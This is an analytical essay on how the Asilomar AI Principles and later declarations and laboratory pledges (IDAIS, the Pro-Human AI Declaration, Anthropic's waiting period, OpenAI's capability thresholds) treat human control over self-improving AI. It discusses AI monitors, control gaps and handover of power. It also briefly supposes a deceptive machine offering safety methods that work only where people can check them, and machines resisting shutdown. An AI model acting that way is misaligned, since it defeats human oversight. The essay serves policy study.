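Principle 22 names no human controller. The "control measures" could consist of one AI system watching another, as in one of Selman's proposals, without a person taking any part. A requirement of human command over self-improvement appears only if one reads the two principles together:

1. If people let a machine improve itself or design its successor, they delegate decisions to it, including what to change and perhaps what counts as better.
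2. Under Principle 16, people should choose whether and how to delegate those decisions.
3. Under Principle 22, if the improvement could be rapid, strict safety and control measures must apply.
4. So people should decide whether and how a machine improves itself, and must keep it under strict control if the improvement could be rapid.

This reading is reasonable but leaves a large gap. Suppose the engineers choose to let machine A begin a line of improvement aimed at designing faster computer chips, and they install an AI monitoring system that checks every successor. The line then runs from A to J without another human decision. The engineers chose to delegate, set the objective, and can point to strict measures, so they seem to have complied with both principles, even though no person has examined any machine after A.

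The conclusion would be stronger if every new machine counted as a new act of delegation. A would then need people's permission before giving B any decisions to make, and B would need it before giving any to C. The text allows this interpretation but doesn't require it. It also doesn't require a stop button, unless one assumes that "control measures" must include one.

Other principles add to the requirements of Principles 16 and 22. Principle 10, on value alignment, states that highly autonomous systems should be designed so that their goals and behaviour "can be assured to align with human values throughout their operation". Assurance is a demanding standard, and "throughout" means that testing a machine once is not enough. But it is unclear whether a machine's operation includes that of its successors. If it does not, a machine could satisfy the principle and still build a successor that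 did not.

Principle 10 can also conflict with Principle 16. In the off-switch game, a robot that is certain of its owner's wishes has no reason to ask her. If it is right about them, its goals and behaviour match her values, but it makes a decision she never chose to delegate. Asimov ranked his laws. The Asilomar principles are unranked, so someone who thinks people are entitled to decide and someone who cares only about results can both sign them and still disagree about this robot.

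Under Principle 17, on non-subversion, people who control highly advanced AI should use that power in ways that respect and improve the social and civic processes on which a healthy society depends. A dictator with a perfectly obedient self-improving machine complies with Principles 16 and 22, because he chooses what to delegate, sets the objectives and keeps strict control. But he breaks Principle 17, and also Principle 23, under which superintelligence should benefit all of humanity.

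Principle 21 requires people to plan for and reduce the risks of AI, especially catastrophic ones, in proportion to their "expected impact". This resembles the biologists' method of matching precautions to the estimated risk. Expected impact usually means a harm's size multiplied by its probability. If a project has a one in a thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected number of deaths is eight million. A sceptic who puts the chance at one in a million still has to plan for 8,000 expected deaths. Principle 21 therefore gives most sceptics some reason to take precautions, though they can scale these to their own estimates. Principle 22 gives them less freedom to do so, because it requires strict measures whatever the probability, as long as rapid improvement is possible.

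### Why a sceptic could sign

The Future of Life Institute also published individual signers' views on particular principles. Its *Discussion About the Asilomar AI Principles* lists 14 posts and 15 interviews. One post is called "When Should Machines Make Decisions?", but none of the titles mentions self-improvement. In the short extracts that the Institute printed with its account of the meeting, the signers came closest to the subject when they disagreed about Principle 19, which advises against strong assumptions about the upper limits of future AI because there is no consensus about them.

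Dan Weld, a computer scientist at the University of Washington, agreed with the principle because he thought a scientist should not make unjustified assumptions about anything. But it bothered him that the principle seemed to imply that superhuman AI might be very close. He worried much more about job losses, and about a terrorist programming an AI to kill people, than about an AI deciding to kill on its own. Roman Yampolskiy in effect replied by comparing AI safety to cryptography, where engineers assume the worst case by default. He argued that if people prepare for the most capable AI and it never arrives, they will still be in great shape.

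Yampolskiy's argument is sound if preparation takes little away from other work. Weld objected that it draws attention from problems he considers more likely. He signed anyway, and the structure of the principles helps to explain how he could. Principle 22 states how people should treat a rapidly self-improving machine if they build one, without predicting that they will. Someone who expects no such machine can accept the rule because he expects never to have to follow it. Nine participants in ten could therefore support Principle 22 without settling the disagreement of 2009.

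Signers also gave different reasons for value alignment. Anca Dragan, a roboticist at Berkeley, expected robots to "optimize whatever we tell them to do" rather than revolt, so she thought people have to specify the world they actually want. Wiener had given the same reason more than half a century earlier. Francesca Rossi, then at IBM, wanted the principle to also cover systems that advise a person who makes the final decision. This matters for human command because such a person may be like Wiener's Roman, who had the last word but always took the Greek's advice.

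Slate Star Codex reports a fear that two teams racing to build superintelligence would both skip safety testing. Principle 5 therefore states that teams should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety. Principle 22 depends on this cooperation because the strict measures it requires take time.

### Objections and replies

Critics found the principles too vague. Blue and Hogan cite the first principle, which sets the goal of research as "not undirected intelligence, but beneficial intelligence". They point out that undirected intelligence can still be beneficial and that intelligence under control can still do harm. They also complain that the principles never define AI or explain what counts as a risk and for whom.

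Aguirre told Gizmodo that the vagueness of "beneficial intelligence" was a strength at such an early stage. "We hope people will interpret it in many ways", he said, because it mattered most that developers think about the consequences of their tools at all. This defence works well for a goal, which people can refine as they work towards it, but poorly for Principle 22, which is supposed to restrain someone. A laboratory that may interpret "strict" in many ways will be tempted to choose the least demanding interpretation.

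Early principles can be vague if somebody has the job of filling in the details. After the 1975 meeting, the National Institutes of Health did this within about 17 months. In 2017 nobody had that job for AI, and Quartz concluded that the industry still needed to agree on which kinds of research are hazardous and how to limit them.

The principles also made no provision for enforcement, updates or government oversight, so, as Gizmodo pointed out, developers could break them without consequences. Patrick Lin, a philosopher who attended the meeting, answered that norms can shape behaviour without legal penalties. His example was the Ottawa Treaty against anti-personnel landmines. The United States had not signed it but, he said, abided by it anyway because global condemnation would harm the country politically and economically.

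Lin's example shows that a norm needs violations that others can recognise and condemn, as other countries can when a government lays landmines. Outsiders cannot see how a laboratory supervises a self-improving system, and even if they could, they would disagree about whether the supervision was strict. Condemnation would probably come only after an accident. Gizmodo also suggested that a company making enormous profits from a superintelligent AI might not care about condemnation.

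Hibbard (2017), in *The Asilomar AI Principles Should Include Transparency About the Purpose and Means*, objected that the two principles on transparency, which cover the causes of harm and court decisions, were much too narrow. He argued that much of what advanced AI does will be too complex and subtle for people to perceive. A laboratory could comply with both principles without telling the public that it was running a self-improving system, as long as the system harmed nobody and was not used in court decisions.

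A third criticism concerns who wrote the list. Blue and Hogan describe an invitation-only meeting at which people who develop and profit from AI set the terms for later public discussion of it. They argue that this gives everyone else a passive role, and that the Institute used the process to promote its own concern with the far future. They also note that biologists already had doubts about the Asilomar model. At a follow-up meeting in 2000, which included organisers of the 1975 conference, participants agreed that the original format no longer suited their field, partly because commercial interests had undermined scientists' claim to govern themselves. AI in 2017 was at least as commercial, and GeekWire reported that the signers of the principles included Musk and DeepMind's Demis Hassabis.

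Aguirre replied that the organisers wanted a very diverse group but also wanted to rely on the developers, who understand what they are building. The participants did include economists, lawyers, philosophers and a UN weapons inspector. Involving developers also has a practical benefit, because a rule against dangerous self-improvement has to bind the people who might do it, and they are more likely to keep a rule they helped to write. But this doesn't explain why only developers and the Institute's other guests should take part. Nearly 2,300 people had endorsed the principles by the time Gizmodo reported on them, and California's legislature endorsed them the following year, but these endorsers could only accept a text that others had finished.

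The guest list was a problem even for someone who cares only about safety. The Slate Star Codex author noticed that the participants were mostly American and European and had few contacts among Chinese or Russian AI researchers. He asked any who were reading his blog to get in touch. Vinge had argued that a single builder could defeat a restriction, and some of the most likely builders had not been asked whether they would accept this one.

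## How later rules and pledges restated the requirement, 2017 to 2026

Asilomar's Principle 22 called for strict control of self-improving systems, but it did not define "strict" or name anyone responsible. Between 2017 and 2026, advisers, legislators, scientists and laboratories wrote their own versions. Some differ from the Asilomar text by only a few words, but those differences can determine whether a laboratory may let a series of self-improving machines run without anyone examining it.

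### Command over use

The phrase "human-in-command" entered European policy in the same year as the Asilomar principles. In May 2017 the European Economic and Social Committee, which advises the EU's institutions on behalf of employers, trade unions and other groups, called for a human-in-command approach to AI, in which machines remain machines and people keep control of them at all times. In 2019 the EU's "Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI", written by an expert group, defined the phrase more closely as the ability to oversee a system's overall activity, including its effects on society, and to decide when and how to use it, or whether to use it at all.

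The committee's phrase "at all times" goes further than Principle 16, which covers only the choice to delegate a decision, not the ability to take it back. Being in command also differs from being in the loop. A doctor who has to approve every diagnosis a machine makes is in the loop, but she is not in command if nobody at her hospital is allowed to stop using the machine.

However, the 2019 definition concerns how a system is used. The hospital might be free to stop using its diagnostic machine while the manufacturer lets each version design the next. The hospital would then command the present version, but nobody would command the design of its successor. Both European texts were also only advisory.

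California's legislature endorsed the Asilomar principles in 2018. The introduced text of another resolution, ACR 96, available on the legislation-tracking site LegiScan, repeats all 23 principles, with 16 and 22 unchanged. They appear in the "whereas" clauses, which give the resolution's background. Such a resolution expresses the legislature's opinion and creates no duty that a court could enforce. Legislators could have specified the precautions, as the National Institutes of Health did for the biologists, but they copied Principle 22 without defining "strict".

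### Approval for every successor

In March 2024, leading scientists met in Beijing for one of the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS). According to the newsletter AI Safety in China, the 24 signatories of the meeting's statement included the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Yao, and the former Chinese vice foreign minister Fu Ying. Few participants at Asilomar had known any Chinese researchers, so this statement had a better chance of reaching AI developers whom the 2017 principles had missed.

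IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* requires that AI systems be unable to copy or improve themselves "without explicit human approval and assistance". The same limit applies to their building new systems of similar or greater ability.

Principle 22 covers machines *designed to* improve themselves in a way that could be rapid, whereas the Beijing rule covers any machine *able to* improve itself, at any speed. The Beijing rule therefore applies to a fault-finding program that is unexpectedly good at improving its own training code, and to a machine that improves by only 10 per cent a year. It also covers successors, so on a natural reading machine I may not build machine J until a person agrees. A laboratory could still claim that one approval at the start covers the whole line from A to J.

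The word "assistance" makes that claim harder to defend. If a person has to help as well as approve, a machine is never allowed to do the whole job alone, even if everyone wants it to. But the signatories did not specify how much help is enough, so an engineer who switches on the computers has arguably assisted.

The rule may also be too broad. Samuel's checkers program improved itself by changing its own weights, without anyone approving each change. If switching it on counted as approval of every later change, the same reasoning would permit the line from A to J. But requiring separate approval for every change would make ordinary machine learning impossible, because training repeatedly adjusts a vast number of settings. The rule should therefore require a new decision only at defined steps, such as a new version or a set gain in ability.

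A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, would require developers to demonstrate to their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as those from Beijing. Under Principle 22, a laboratory that sincerely doubted an intelligence explosion could conclude that the rule did not apply to it, but here it would have to convince the authorities. This is difficult, because a thousand failed attempts at self-improvement show only that the machine failed with the tools and time it had. The signatories also suggested making market access depend on compliance, which would give countries and companies a reason to comply.

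### From strict control to a ban

*The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) replaces the requirement for human control with a prohibition. Dawn's *Left, right and faithful unite to demand human control over AI* (2026) describes the coalition behind it, which includes the conservative Steve Bannon, progressives, labour unions and faith groups. The Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2017 Asilomar conference, publishes the declaration.

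The declaration repeats Principle 16's sentence that humans should choose how and whether to delegate decisions, but omits the ending about "human-chosen objectives". The omission matters little, because that phrase did not rule out a machine that resists being switched off. The declaration adds that powerful systems must have an off switch, and that people should have the "authority and capacity" to understand and override AI. The word "capacity" is useful because people can lose the skill to overrule a machine while still having the authority to do it.

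AI systems also "must not be designed so that they can" copy themselves, "autonomously self-improve" or resist shutdown. A laboratory can't satisfy this rule by calling its precautions strict, but it can argue about what "autonomously" means. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude was leading 26 per cent of its model research and development. The Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic's Claude starts building its own successor as AI safety debate intensifies* (2026) explains that this means Claude can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while people supervise it. If that share rose to 99 per cent and one engineer spent an afternoon approving each new model, she would have little idea what she was approving, but the laboratory could still say that its system did not improve itself autonomously.

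A separate rule in the declaration, which doesn't depend on this word, would prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. This would give the public a say it did not have at Asilomar. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a union body, supported the spirit of the declaration but also asked for workers to have a formal voice within AI research and development. Under its proposal, the humans who choose would include more than a laboratory's managers and engineers.

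That July, a third group, an assembly on AI and nuclear weapons, took a more permissive position in the *Rome Declaration for an Unarmed and Disarming Peace* (2026). The Arms Control Association's *Nobel Laureates Call for Slowing AI, Nuclear Arms Races* describes the assembly. The declaration says that no organisation should start, and no government should permit, fully automated self-improvement without the means to monitor it and, if needed, halt it. Unlike Principle 22, it names who has to act. But it allows full automation as long as people can monitor and stop the process, so it does not answer Wiener's objection that they may understand the danger too late.

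### What the laboratories promised

In June 2026 Anthropic wrote that it expected to slow down or pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It did not promise to give up self-improvement alone, because it thought a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who was in front. It also said that a joint pause would be hard to check, because training runs are far easier to hide than missile silos, and that whoever secretly continued could take the lead. The argument is reasonable, but it made Anthropic's restraint depend on a verification system that did not exist.

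By the autumn both leading laboratories, OpenAI and Anthropic, had rejected full automation, at least for the time being. In September OpenAI said that developers should not pursue fully autonomous self-improvement until they can do it safely. In an early November filing for its share sale, Anthropic wrote that it did not expect to be able to use Claude safely to build successive frontier models without meaningful human oversight or understanding, according to UA.News' *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further at the end of the month, calling full self-improvement "dangerous and ill-advised for any AI company to do", as quoted in Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026).

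These statements are stricter than Principle 22 because they prohibit something it permits under strict control. But they prohibit only the final step, which the machines could not yet take, and leave open how much people may delegate before then.

Principle 22 applies when improvement could be "rapid", and Anthropic's safety policy sets a numerical threshold for this. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) explains that Anthropic can reach the threshold by making two years' normal progress in one, provided that automated research plausibly accounts for a substantial part of the gain. METR, an outside evaluator, estimated that the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate since October 2025, according to The Indian Express. The 95 per cent confidence interval was 1.5 to 2.8, too wide to settle whether the rate had doubled. In a personal post, *AI is dramatically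 accelerating AI research right now*, METR researcher Cotra (2026) judged that Anthropic had already crossed the threshold.

On 10 November Anthropic declared that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. It was sensible to act on a forecast, because by the time an acceleration appears in test scores, the research that caused it is over. Anthropic admitted that it had noticed such an acceleration in its own research only afterwards, which is the kind of delay Wiener had feared.

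Meeting the threshold doesn't stop the research. As Zinner describes the policy, Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for worrying behaviour by people and machines, and publish reports for outside review. The company recommends more demanding measures for the whole industry, but writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally". The policy defines strict control more specifically than the Asilomar principles do, but Anthropic wrote the rules that bind it and can revise them.

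### A speed limit

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026a) argued in September that laboratories must slow the growth of AI's capabilities so that work on the risks could keep up. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026b) proposed turning this into law, with "speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement" among its five elements. The main idea is a waiting period during which a laboratory may not use a new frontier model to make later models more capable. Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted 14 as an experiment, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI*.

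If each model has to come from the one before it, a 14-day wait allows at most 26 generations a year, a 60-day wait allows 6 and a 90-day wait allows 4. If each generation currently takes 90 days, a 14-day wait raises the total to 104 days and cuts the number of generations per year by about 13 per cent. If the machines later needed only 10 days, the same wait would raise the total to 24 days and cut the number by more than half. The rule therefore works like a speed limit, slowing a fast process much more than a slow one.

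Like Yudkowsky's counter, though, it limits the number of steps, not their size. The wait also ends after 14 days whether or not anyone has understood the new model. Chalmers had wanted people to study each generation before deciding whether to allow the next. Amodei's legal version comes closer to this because, Freedom Bunker reports, a qualified agency could extend the wait.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, the mathematician Olle Häggström (2026) considers the 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He compares the laboratories to a driver doing 90 km/h in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. The driver needs to stop, he writes, but Anthropic's offer amounts to slowing to 85. He assumes for the sake of argument that self-improvement, once it took off, would take six more generations of Claude. Six waits of 14 days would then add only 84 days, and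 six waits of 90 days would add 540.

Amodei considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build AI first, and he believes that people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. That promise depends on recognizing danger in time. In Häggström's comparison, a slower driver is safer only if he can see the edge in time to brake. Similarly, a waiting period helps only if people can discover a dangerous model before the period ends. Nobody has shown that two weeks is enough, and the time needed may change as models become harder to understand.

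### A limit on the result

A waiting period would slow development, but OpenAI proposed in November to limit how capable the machines become. It wants "evolving limits" on how smart superintelligence becomes relative to people, and would require developers to show sufficient safeguards before passing each of a series of capability thresholds. It argues that even a perfectly aligned AI may be beyond human control if it is vastly beyond human understanding. Such an AI could satisfy Asilomar's principle on value alignment, so OpenAI is asking for human command in addition to shared values.

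A limit of this kind needs a measure of capability. OpenAI suggests perplexity, alongside other tests. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text. If *p*₁, *p*₂ and so on are the probabilities that the model gave to each of the *N* words that actually came next, then

perplexity = (*p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*ₙ)^(−1/*N*), with *n* = *N*.

A model that gives every correct word a probability of one eighth has a perplexity of 8, meaning it is as uncertain as a person choosing among eight equally likely words. Lower perplexity is better. Laboratories could compute it on the same text, which makes it attractive as a shared standard. But a model can become far more dangerous without predicting text any better, for instance if its owners give it better tools or more time to work. Perplexity also doesn't measure how far a machine's research ability exceeds a person's, the gap OpenAI wants to limit.

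OpenAI set no figure for the limit and expects it to rise as safety techniques and human abilities improve. The first threshold would depend mainly on whether people can still monitor the model. OpenAI also said it would rather not build superintelligence if building it meant giving up human control of the future. This pledge is stronger than anything agreed at Asilomar, but keeping it depends on someone recognising that control is being given up while there is still time to stop.

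These versions differ on a case that Principles 16 and 22 both seem to allow, in which engineers start machine A, install an AI monitor, and let the line run to J without another human decision.

| Version | Whom it binds | May the line run from A to J? |
|---|---|---|
| Asilomar Principle 22 | Nobody named | Yes, if the control measures count as strict |
| IDAIS, Beijing | Developers, under the later statement | No, unless one approval covers the whole line |
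| Pro-Human AI Declaration | Designers, by implication | No, if building a successor counts as self-improvement |
| Rome Declaration | Organisations and governments | Yes, if people have the means to monitor and halt it |
| Anthropic's waiting period | Anthropic | Yes under this rule alone, with 14-day waits |
| OpenAI's proposal | All frontier developers, if they agree | Only until the next capability threshold, unless safeguards are sufficient |

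### Asking the machine how to control it

Good had hoped that the machine would tell people how to keep it under control. In April 2026 Anthropic published a small experiment along these lines. It gave a group of Claude agents an open problem in AI safety, roughly whether a weaker model can reliably supervise a stronger one. If it can, people might use a model they understand to check a stronger model that they don't understand.

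The score had a floor and a ceiling. The floor was the weak supervisor's own performance, and the ceiling was the strong model's performance after training on correct answers. A method's result is the share of the gap that it recovers:

(result − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

If the floor were 60 and the ceiling 80, for example, a method that reached 70 would recover half the gap. Two human researchers recovered about 23 per cent of the actual gap in roughly a week. The agents recovered 97 per cent over 800 cumulative hours, using about $18,000 of computing. They designed every experiment themselves, proposing hypotheses, running tests and sharing their findings with one another.

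The comparison isn't quite equal, since two people can't put in 800 hours in an ordinary working week. The result also did not transfer cleanly to production-scale models. Although the agents did the work, people had chosen the problem and written the scoring rules.

The scoring rules matter most for Good's hope. People could trust the 97 per cent because they could check the agents' results against the correct answers. Without those answers, they would face the same circular problem as anyone who followed Good's plan. An experiment like this can still help, because a method that works where people can check it is a better candidate for cases where they can't. But it may fail in those cases, and a deceptive machine would have a reason to offer a method that works only where people can check it.

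Amodei warned that people may not be able to trust alignment research done by an AI system. But Anthropic's two-week waiting period, during which people get to know a new model, applies only to research on making future models more capable. The new model can start on safety research at once.

### Who should decide in the end?

Jason Weston and Jakob Foerster of Meta argued in 2025 that developers should build AI to be good at doing research with people, instead of trying to remove people from the process. They called this "co-improvement" and expected it to be easier to achieve and safer than self-improvement by machines alone. Vinge had similar hopes for teams of people and computers.

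As in Vinge's teams, the people can become the slow part. Anthropic cites Amdahl's law, by which the parts of a process that are not sped up limit the pace of the whole. If people do 5 per cent of the work and machines do the rest instantly, research can go at most 20 times as fast as before; if people do 1 per cent, the limit is 100 times. So the fewer people remain, the more a laboratory gains by removing another one. The OpenAI employee known as roon, whom Zvi Mowshowitz quotes, sees this in practice and writes that, whatever an organisation's original goal, it ends up bringing AI about faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

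OpenAI's Boaz Barak also believes that people should keep control, and he would use AI to help them. In his plan, well-aligned systems monitor other systems and stay far enough ahead to keep them from endangering the world. This requires a cap on the rate of progress, but Mowshowitz reports that Barak does not know a good way to set or enforce one. Anthropic's waiting period and OpenAI's thresholds are early attempts at such a cap.

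Mowshowitz doubts that any of these plans would last. He thinks the alternatives to letting AIs take charge either involve something worse or are too unstable to survive. The only plan he knows that avoids both a handover and an equally bad outcome is not to build superintelligent AI. He may be right about the plans he has examined, and he says he would welcome a better one. But one determined builder could defeat his own plan, which is the weakness Vinge identified, so it needs verification at least as much as a slowdown does.

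Others reportedly accept a handover. Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI* relays an Axios report, based on unnamed sources, that some Anthropic employees believed people will and should safely hand over authority instead of fighting to keep it. Meta's Alexandr Wang publicly opposed transferring control of society to AI, and Anthropic disputed the account of its views. If people are going to lose control anyway, the case for a handover is stronger than its critics allow, because an orderly transfer to a machine with decent aims would be better than losing a struggle to whichever machine is strongest. But the argument depends on the loss being inevitable, and people who treat it as certain will do less to prevent it.

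Amodei rejected the view the report attributed to his company. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have always promised better and faster decisions, and that people should not give up self-determination even if the promise is true. NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* quotes him as saying that this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He therefore defends human command as a right, whether or not it leads to better results.

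He also distinguished governing from doing tasks. An AI that drives a car or designs a cancer drug does not rule anyone, and he thinks such delegation is often good. The distinction is fair for a single car, but enough delegated tasks can add up to government. If ministers let AI draft the budget, assess the alternatives and predict how people will vote, they are like Wiener's Roman, who gave every order but made few of the decisions. Designing the next AI is another task that affects who decides later. Amodei allows for this and wants limits on that work, because machines might otherwise improve too fast for people to control them or adjust.

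Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy* argues that any legitimate democratic process would first decide whether to build such machines at all. It says Amodei has already made that choice for everyone else and offers them a say only in the details. He told CBS in September that he could imagine "some kind of joint governance" by a combination of elected governments, but was unsure about handing over the company. He could also reply that Congress can pass stricter limits than the ones he proposes. But if people are entitled to govern themselves even when a machine would decide better, they are also entitled to govern themselves when a company would decide better. In November 2026, Anthropic was still choosing the length of its own waiting period.
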